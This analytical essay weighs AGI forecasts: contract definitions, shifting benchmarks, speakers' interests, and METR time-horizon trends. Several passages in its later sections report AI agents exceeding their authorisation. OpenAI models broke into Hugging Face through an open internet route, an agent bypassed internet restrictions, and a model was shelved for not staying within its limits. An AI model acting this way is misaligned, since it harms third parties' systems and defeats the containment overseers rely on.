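For several years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI worth billions of dollars depended on the term "AGI". Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology but could lose some of them if OpenAI declared it had reached AGI, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

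In 2018, OpenAI publicly defined AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, a standard that would be hard to apply in court. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that in 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft privately agreed that OpenAI would have AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant can check profits, but they don't measure what a system can do. OpenAI could earn that much by selling systems like today's to more people, or it could build a machine that does any job and earn much less because several competitors had built one too.

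In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that Microsoft would keep important rights until 2032 and that an independent panel would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. They dropped the AGI clause on April 27, 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, however far the technology advances. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft end in 2030 and don't depend on AGI either. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) describes another revision in July, but the main change it reports, the end of Microsoft's exclusive access, was already part of April's deal.

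The two companies had tried using a profit figure and a panel of judges to determine when AGI had arrived, but they eventually settled on fixed dates. The change is good evidence that the term "AGI" is too vague for a contract. It is weaker evidence of when they expect AGI, because the immediate reason for the talks was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon.

### Standards that rise and standards that fall

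People can keep AGI permanently out of reach by changing its definition. They stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence once a computer had mastered it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recalls that the Turing test seemed almost impossible for decades. Now that language models can pass a version of it, Quattrociocchi and colleagues call it easy to game. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) reports that many people have said their dog is more intelligent than ChatGPT. Metaculus first used "artificial general intelligence" for a system that passed the four easier tests, but now calls such a system "weakly general".

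Some of this is reasonable, since Deep Blue's narrowness was a good reason to stop relying on chess. Pinker thinks it makes no sense to settle an empirical question with a single benchmark, because researchers need more sensitive tests as they learn more. But a sceptic could also use that principle to dismiss any result. Critics still make a claim that others can check if they reject a test before a machine passes it, or if they reject it afterwards and name the next result that would change their minds. Unlike the dog owners, Marcus made such a claim with his list of ten feats.

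François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has a definition of AGI that stays the same even as the tests change. He says we will have AGI when nobody can make a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wary of this approach because each new ARC test gives companies another score to chase.

Others lower the standard until something meets it. A single lucky success would satisfy Huang's definition. Suppose an AI agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making an app that briefly earns a billion dollars. If a million agents try, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, even though almost all of them fail. The experts' definition requires a system to perform reliably, which is much harder.

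OpenAI's standard has also become easier to meet. In 2018 it required a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, much of which is physical. Brockman now asks for a "jagged" system that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer. He may have good reasons for the change, since a machine could matter enormously without doing physical work. But speakers who lower the standard should also promise less, because an agent that makes one popular app is no reason to expect cures for most diseases.

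### Three claims with tests attached

The best reply to the argument from vagueness is to stop using the term "AGI" and name a task instead. A related proposal is to keep AGI as a goal but define it better. Researchers at Google DeepMind, for example, grade systems by levels, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that better definitions may help, but they doubt that this is enough, because "intelligence" has such strong associations that people will keep projecting utopias and disasters onto it. They also want the field to have many goals, not one. Both points are fair, but neither counts against a forecaster who names a task, and their own first recommendation is to describe goals in highly specific language.

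Companies can train a model for a task they know about in advance, so the best tests use problems written after the model is finished. Two people who agree on a test may still disagree about when a model will pass it, but they can find out who was right.

OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher is the easiest claim to test, because OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target date of March 2028. Since this is a target, OpenAI could miss it without having made a false prediction. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it already had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. A researcher should be able to choose its own approach to an open question and pursue it for months. To test for this, outside specialists could give the system ten unpublished questions in machine learning, then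 judge its papers alongside papers by people, without knowing which were which. If they accepted the system's papers about as often as the others, and nobody had repaired the work along the way, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI had met its target. It would count against OpenAI if people still had to choose the experiments or rescue most of the projects at the end of March 2028. A rise in the share of code written by AI wouldn't be enough, because much of research is deciding what is worth coding.

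Altman's statement that the singularity has begun needs a definition before anyone can test it. If he means that AI is speeding up its own development, each improvement of a given size should take less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the last, so the second takes 8 months and the third a little over 5. Infinitely many improvements would then take 12/(1 − 2/3), or 36 months, at which point the curve of progress would be vertical. If every improvement takes 12 months, the machines keep getting better but there is no singularity. Physical limits would stop the real curve long before it became vertical, so the evidence to look for is several successive intervals, each shorter than the last.

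More money and more computers could also shorten the intervals, so only the speed-up they don't explain should count as evidence for Altman's claim. Intervals that stayed the same, or shrank only as fast as spending rose, would count against it. He says the process is already under way and that progress will speed up again in 2027, so the end of that year is a fair first deadline. If he means only that we live in an extraordinary time, no result could count against his claim, so the critics' argument succeeds and the claim deserves no weight as a forecast.

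LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). One success would refute him, but no number of failures could prove him right, so his claim has no natural deadline. "Language model" is also one of two vague terms in the claim. Today's chatbots combine a language model with search tools, images and training by trial and error, and LeCun would have to say how much of this engineers can add before the result stops being a language model. A system could reasonably still count as one if a model trained mainly to predict text provides most of its abilities.

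For "human-level", LeCun could use the expert panel's definition or one of his favourite examples, that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. If a system built around a language model met the panel's definition, he would be wrong. If such a system learned to drive that quickly, it would be strong evidence against him, though a single skill wouldn't prove him wrong. It would count in his favour if a system based on a different principle reached human level first, or if language models stopped improving on fixed tests for several years while companies kept spending more on them. October 2032, the median date for the harder Metaculus question, would be a sensible time to check, though a failure by then would support him only modestly. His 2022 claim about the object on the table was easier to check because it named a task.

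## Whether a speaker's interest discredits the claim

Claims that AGI is near take years to test, and in the meantime many people judge them by asking who benefits. Company leaders clearly do, because belief in AGI brings them investors, staff and political attention. People also tend to say what benefits them. Some critics conclude that everyone should disbelieve Altman or Brockman when he says AGI is near.

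Both premises are true often enough to matter, but they support a weaker conclusion. A man selling his house will say that the roof doesn't leak whether or not it does. A buyer who hears this learns almost nothing about the roof, and she doesn't learn that it leaks.

### What a chief executive's word is worth

Suppose a listener thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving soon. Suppose also, with invented figures, that a chief executive would say AGI is near with a probability of 0.9 if it were near and 0.8 if it weren't, because he has a company to promote either way. In 1,000 such cases, AGI would be near in 100, and the executive would say so in 90 of them. It would not be near in the other 900, but he would say it was in 720. He would therefore be right in 90 of the 810 cases where he says AGI is near, or 11%. His claim should raise the listener's estimate by about one percentage point.

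A well-known sceptic who said the same thing would deserve far more attention. Suppose she is slow to change her mind, so the probability that she would say AGI is near is 0.3 if it is near and 0.03 if it isn't. She would say "soon" correctly in 30 of the 1,000 cases and wrongly in 27, so the listener should raise the probability that AGI is near from 10% to 53%. The likelihood ratio is 10 for her and 1.125 for the executive.

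| Speaker | Says "soon" if AGI is near | Says "soon" if it isn't | Listener's estimate after "soon" | Listener's estimate after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| Known sceptic | 30% | 3% | 53% | 7% |

People learn most from a statement they didn't expect that speaker to make. An executive who admitted that AGI was a long way off would halve the listener's estimate, while the sceptic's usual denial would lower it by only three points. Hinton's change of mind about how soon AI might overtake people is a partial example, but he was never a sceptic about neural networks, so his ratio should be well below 10.

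An executive's claim that AGI is near would count as evidence against it only if he were more likely to make the claim when AGI was far off. A company close to AGI might keep quiet to avoid alerting regulators and competitors, while a company that was stuck might promise more to keep its investors, as the supporters of xenotransplantation did when their problems mounted. But if the executive's two figures were reversed, so that he had a 0.8 chance of making the claim when AGI was near and a 0.9 chance when it was far off, the listener's estimate that AGI was near would fall only from 10% to 9%.

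How much an executive's claim should move a listener depends mostly on how often executives say "soon" when it isn't true. Executives have information that others lack. Axios describes insiders who work with unreleased models and consider the danger a clear reality, not hype. If that knowledge made an executive half as likely to say "soon" when AGI wasn't near as when it was, the ratio would be 2, and a listener who started at about 10% should move to 18%. Musk's failed predictions suggest that his ratio is lower.

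Agreement among executives adds less evidence than it seems to. Ten independent speakers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would together raise the listener's probability for the claim from 10% to 27%. But the heads of AI companies have similar interests, hire one another's staff and read one another's essays, so the tenth speaker adds very little evidence beyond the first.

### Warnings as advertising

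Some critics think a company leader who says that AI might kill everyone is promoting it, even though the warning doesn't sound like a sales pitch. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that relies on a technology's hype and also adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to "emotion AI", software supposed to read people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which the paper treats as a worry about a mythical version of the technology. Campaigners then got lawmakers to look at the harm real emotion AI was doing.

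Criticism can also help the company it attacks. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* cites Joseph Bernstein's argument about Facebook. Many people blamed Brexit and Trump's 2016 victory on Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data. Bernstein thought this alarm supported Facebook's sales pitch, since a website that can swing an election can presumably also persuade people to buy things. The journalist Brian Merchant made the same point about OpenAI, which he thought needn't worry about scaring off customers because it markets its technology as frighteningly powerful.

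*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several ways talk of extinction can benefit technology companies. It makes their products look powerful, attracts investment, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. It also lets companies call for regulation of future systems while avoiding regulation of the ones they already sell. Companies can benefit in these ways even if everyone involved is sincere, and the paper warns that well-meaning academics can serve corporate interests without intending to.

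Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) says more cautiously in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings can double as a pitch. A column on the technology news site ITWeb complains that AI companies first asked for money because of what AI would achieve and now treat its dangers as "another reason to ask for more money".

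There is some evidence that warnings don't hurt a company's value. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. Anthropic was then weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, reported that investors weren't troubled and called the prospect of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". But investors may have ignored the warning and bought the shares because Anthropic's revenue was growing fast. Showing that the warning helped would require finding investors who paid more because of it.

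Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, which would be a strange admission if the company were advertising. The warnings have led Senator Bernie Sanders to propose a ban on superintelligence, and no company would want its marketing to have that effect.

If talk of extinction sold AI well, every AI company should use it, but Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek mostly don't. Amodei also published his most hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024, when Anthropic badly needed investors. This is decent evidence against the view that warnings are mainly marketing. It isn't conclusive, because the three companies' silence may be as self-interested as other companies' warnings. All three have released models for anyone to download, and frightened governments might forbid that.

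Some critics doubt new warnings because of what happened after earlier ones. In *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a Straits Times columnist recalls that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it was supposedly too dangerous. OpenAI later released it, and little happened except that people became more curious about the company. The columnist saw the same tactic in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a few approved companies. The GPT-2 episode is a good reason to doubt a company that only calls its model dangerous. But Anthropic also had evidence, because Mythos had found previously unknown security flaws in several operating systems. The people who maintain those systems can check whether a flaw is real, whatever Anthropic hopes to gain by reporting it.

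The comparison with tobacco weakens the critics' argument more than they notice. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, describes how American cigarette executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. AI companies, he says, instead flood the public with potential future risks. But if a company can help its sales by either playing down a danger or playing it up, nobody can tell its motives from what it says about danger. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* observes that the executives who once gave the warnings are now telling everyone to calm down.

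Internal documents settled the question for tobacco companies, and researchers have compared a fossil fuel producer's public statements with its own climate projections. Critics of AI companies cite no similar evidence. The little testimony available suggests that executives say less in public than they believe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives choose their words carefully to seem sensible in the press and voice their fears in private. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reproduces his posts in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

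Coxon also addressed why people who fear AI keep building it. He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) gives a similar reply to the accusation that Musk warns about AI to increase his sales, arguing that commercial competition makes the race hard to stop. People can therefore fear a technology and build it without being dishonest, although the belief that somebody worse would otherwise build it is very convenient for anyone who wants to build it.

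### When speaking costs something

A listener can avoid some of this guesswork by looking at what people give up. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their shares. With the company about to go public, staying two more months could have earned him a lot of money. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. But he still held shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before, so he was less free of interests than some reports suggested. He stood to profit from his warnings of catastrophe if such warnings raise the value of AI companies.

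Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said. The science writer Philip Ball thinks the talk of extinction is a fantasy, but in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) he accepts that Coxon was truly worried and that Hubinger was acting in good faith. The attention Coxon received is a poor explanation for his giving up the shares. A public resignation can build a reputation that leads to other work, and his post had more than 150 million views within two days, but he couldn't have counted on that audience.

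A sincere speaker can still be wrong. Coxon mainly claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. He was in a good position to know what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger agreed with him, but he offered much less evidence that they were right. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, gives him credit for losing the shares but complains that he provided no emails, specific incidents or dangerous project that someone could stop. When CNN asked how extinction might happen, Coxon cited the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and that he was worried about what competition would do later.

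AI companies also attract people who expect superintelligence before they join. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates in *The Three AI Pills* that a large percentage of employees at the leading companies expect it within a natural lifetime. Among thousands of such people, a few will probably become frightened enough to leave whether or not superintelligence is near. Gray (2026) reports in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril". We might expect about two resignations a year in either case. If most of a company's senior researchers left, that would be harder to explain, especially if they hadn't believed in short timelines when they joined.

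The employees' letter of July 2026 is weaker evidence than Coxon's resignation, because signing a letter doesn't require anyone to give up a job or shares, though it may annoy an employer. Colleagues also persuade one another to sign, some people sign out of loyalty to friends, and others may hope that new rules will slow down a competitor. A hundred signatures on one letter are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred people reaching the same view separately.

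Companies can also act against their apparent interests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). After one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access on September 20, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

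One explanation is that OpenAI's leaders were frightened of what they were building. Another is that they feared legal consequences, since a person who did what the agents did to Hugging Face might have gone to prison. A third, for the shelved release, is commercial: few businesses would buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. These explanations are compatible, and the last two would make sense even if AGI were fifty years away. A two-week pause also costs a company little money if it can keep selling its existing models.

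Advertising is the weakest explanation for reports of models escaping their limits. Kirsten Korosec, a TechCrunch editor, suggested that such reports can unintentionally show off a model's ability, because nobody worries about losing control of a weak model. Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents didn't look like carefully packaged publicity and gave him the impression that companies didn't fully understand how their models behaved. O'Kane's reading is more likely, because a company that wanted to show off its models' hacking skills could have done so without breaking into somebody else's computers and then shelving a product.

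Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames the break-in on OpenAI's security, because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. But the models still had to find and use that route, so poor security is a better explanation of why they could get out than of how they managed the attack.

A company can endorse a slowdown much more easily than it can pause its own work. Anthropic has written that it would probably be good to slow AI development if that were possible, but that a slowdown could backfire if less cautious companies caught up. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, dismisses this as "zero calorie fantasy fluff". He is right that the statement doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, since it depends on coordination that doesn't exist. It may still be sincere, but a company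 that only wanted to look responsible could have written the same thing, so readers can learn very little about Anthropic from it.

### Who gets treated as an expert

Ball thinks working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators on AI. In a longer article for Prospect, he argues that journalists have let AI companies set the terms of the debate. Coxon was a 27-year-old junior researcher, but broadcasters assumed he knew best because he had helped to make the technology. Ball also cites Hinton telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", to which the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god."

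The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes in the same article, objects to how journalists decide who is an expert. In Ball's account, they believe people in the industry whether those people promise paradise or predict extinction, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender also told the BBC that the companies' warnings are part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" and distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

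Bender has a strong case on many subjects. Someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of how drugs reach patients or how workers cope with losing their jobs, and drug developers should get more attention than Hassabis when he predicts an end to disease. But the people who train models know things that linguists don't about what next year's models will be able to do. Ball would need to show that outsiders have predicted AI's abilities better than insiders, and the record doesn't support that. Musk and Amodei gave dates that were too early, but the superforecasters, who had no stake in the industry, expected AI to win a gold medal in mathematics later than it did.

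Ball also asks, rightly, why no journalist wanted to know how Hubinger had arrived at 10%, a number that seemed arbitrary to Ball. Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something that has never happened. Such a number usefully summarizes what Hubinger believes, but it gives everyone else nothing to check.

Those who warn of the danger reply that people should ignore motives and look at the technology. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they point out that researchers were worried years before today's AI companies existed. They add that a chief executive's reasons for talking about danger have no bearing on how smart machines would behave.

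They are right about that, and so critics can't answer their argument by exposing Altman. But many of the people who repeat the warning don't give an argument. Sanders told *Newsnight* that anyone who didn't listen to the experts' own warnings would have to be a "moron". He was asking viewers to trust those experts, so viewers should know what the experts stand to gain. Yudkowsky and Soares have interests too, since they sell a book and run an institute that depends on donors who share their fears.

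### What sceptics stand to gain

Sceptics can also gain from their claims. Bender co-wrote a book called *The AI Con*. LeCun has started a company that is building AI on different principles from language models, so he gains if investors think language models are a dead end. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns about harms that automated systems already cause, and talk of extinction competes with that work for attention. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, the journalist O'Connell (2026) is unusually open about his position. He wrote a sceptical book about transhumanists in 2017, and he says Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars from a settlement with authors whose books it had used. The debt might make him resent the company, but it also gives him a small reason to hope that it stays in business.

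These stakes are tiny compared with the fortunes of company founders, but people can have reason to defend what they have said without a fortune at stake. Simon owned no AI company, yet forty years later he was still calling his failed predictions a success.

Marcus, a sceptic, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up. By announcing that AGI was near, he says, they gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He blames them in part for the American defence secretary's attempt to force Anthropic to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. This may be right, but he gives little evidence that officials got the idea from people who feared AI. They could have got it from the companies, from China's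 progress or from using the models themselves. Even if the warnings did cause this harm, they could still be true.

Marcus's case against short timelines rests on faults in language models that he traces back to problems he described in 1998. If those faults are as deep as he says, he was right before almost anyone else, so he has a strong personal reason to keep finding them. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that he was hard-pressed to find any field in which language models truly acted without human intervention. A year later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while nobody was watching. Some of his other complaints from that summer may still be correct, such as his claim that models don't reliably update their beliefs, and readers can test them without knowing anything about his career.

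Marcus also writes that society should work much harder on AI safety, because even 10 or 20 years wouldn't be a lot of time. He isn't making a forecast here, but he is treating AGI between about 2035 and 2046 as a serious possibility, which is earlier than the expert panel's median of 2050. A sceptic might prefer not to say this, so it deserves more weight than another of his articles about what language models get wrong.

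Some critics of AI also predict what they would like to be true. In *Future Fatigue*, Salvaggio (2025), himself a critic of the industry, describes opponents of AI who expect the market to collapse and end the problem for them. He calls this wishful thinking and compares it with faith in AGI. An opponent of AI would probably predict a crash whether or not one was coming, so her prediction should persuade a listener about as little as a chief executive's promise does.

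## Whether measured trends support a near date

The best case for an early date is based on test results, because it doesn't require trusting company leaders or sceptics. AI systems have been completing longer and longer tasks for years. If that continues, the argument goes, they will eventually handle tasks so long and varied that only a general intelligence could do them, and at the present pace this will happen soon. The argument assumes that the tests measure the right thing, that the growth will continue, and that a machine able to complete long enough tasks would be general.

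### How METR measures a time horizon

Most people who argue from measured trends that machine intelligence will arrive soon rely on work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

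METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. The researchers start with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can mark automatically. They pay professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and average the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks they have to estimate the time.) An AI agent, meaning a model with tools, then tries each task six times. Finally, the researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

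*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as four hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the two figures fit a curve with *b* equal to 1. On that curve, the model would complete 94% of one-hour tasks and 29% of 40-hour tasks, and reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks.

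When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its 50% horizon, the model always completed about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. Horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours.

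The first five values below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Released 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
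| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The last two intervals are so wide because METR had few tasks that were too hard for these models, and researchers need many such tasks to find the point where a model fails half the time. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

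### From 16 hours to a working month

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time at 89 days for models released since 2024. Other recent estimates are close to four months.

To estimate when a model will have a horizon of one working month, we can count how many times the horizon must double from 16 hours. A working month is 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year), so this takes log<sub>2</sub>(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. The table repeats the calculation from both ends of METR's interval.

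| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 13 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 5 months | 6 months | 11 months |

Starting from a 16-hour horizon, the projected dates for a month-long horizon run from January 2027 to March 2028. Across all the starting points and paces, the range is August 2026 to September 2028. The earliest date has passed and was probably wrong. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful models available in November could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is well short of a month. Even the latest date is less than two years away, so uncertainty about the starting point and the pace alone can't move a month-long horizon into the 2030s.

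Independent checks mostly support METR's growth rate, though not its exact horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that some people failed. Every doubling time he calculated was within 10% of METR's. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the dates above by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. He couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. That would distort the doubling time too.

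Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), objected to using human time to measure difficulty at all. Moravec's paradox is a good reason to worry about this, because tasks that are quick for people can be very hard for machines. Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), tested the relationship on 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while growing from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a lot. That makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive, but the later growth, from o1 to Mythos, was nearly all in the range where human time measures difficulty well.

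It is harder to test whether the growth will continue. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But the first part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, as it did for chip clock speeds before they stopped rising. A seven-year trend is good evidence about the next doubling, but weaker evidence about each one after that.

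A separate measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. According to a rule of thumb that Naam quotes, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year would double the horizon about every 4.3 months. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring, but both depend on tests with clear answers, so both could be wrong for the same reason.

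### What happens at 80%

The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A manager who has to check all of an agent's work may still save little time if half of it is wrong.

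These four numbers are just enough to draw a curve like METR's for each month, if every task is placed at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled every five months, nearly as fast as METR's, while its 80% horizon barely moved. The agents had become much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve far below two hours. But Naam, who used more of OpenAI's data and adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks, also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, and Google's at nine.

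Naam compares these figures with 80% horizons inferred from the capabilities index, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. His case is strong at 80%, but the difference is much smaller at 50%, where 16 hours is about seven times as long as 2 hours 15 minutes. METR's choice of people could account for all of that difference, because the people it times are new to each project. Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR times at 16 hours could take one of OpenAI's own researchers less than two.

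A fixed gap between test results and real work delays the forecast date but doesn't change the trend. If real work lags behind the tests by a factor of seven and doubles every four months, it will reach today's test results in about 11 months. A growing gap is a more serious problem, and the gap at 80% reliability seems to be growing. Higher reliability matters because a company that lets an agent pay its suppliers can't accept the 50% failure rate that a researcher might when trying out ideas that are easy to test.

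OpenAI's figures have a weakness that METR's don't, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in those choices, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The figures overstate the improvement if the researchers have learned what agents are good at, and understate it if they have started handing over harder work.

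### Tidy tests and untidy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program marks the answer. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways these tasks differ from real work. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, seldom has to use a scarce resource carefully, and is rarely punished for a mistake. He concludes that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. That is too strong, because a model that can't fix a well-described bug is unlikely to fix a badly described one. A short horizon would therefore be good evidence against AGI, though a long one is weaker evidence for it.

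METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects a single model's horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Someone who extrapolates from the software tasks to a date for AGI is therefore relying on one of the domains where AI performs best.

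METR's newest measurements, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), include much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The difference makes sense because companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a program can check the answer and hard when nobody will know for a year whether an idea was good.

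Benchmarks can also have faults that raise or lower scores. On SWE-bench Verified, bad tests lowered scores, while problems that models had seen in training raised them. METR keeps many of its tasks private so that models can't train on them, and its staff review runs in which an agent may have cheated. It still had to correct a statistical mistake in March 2026, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months.

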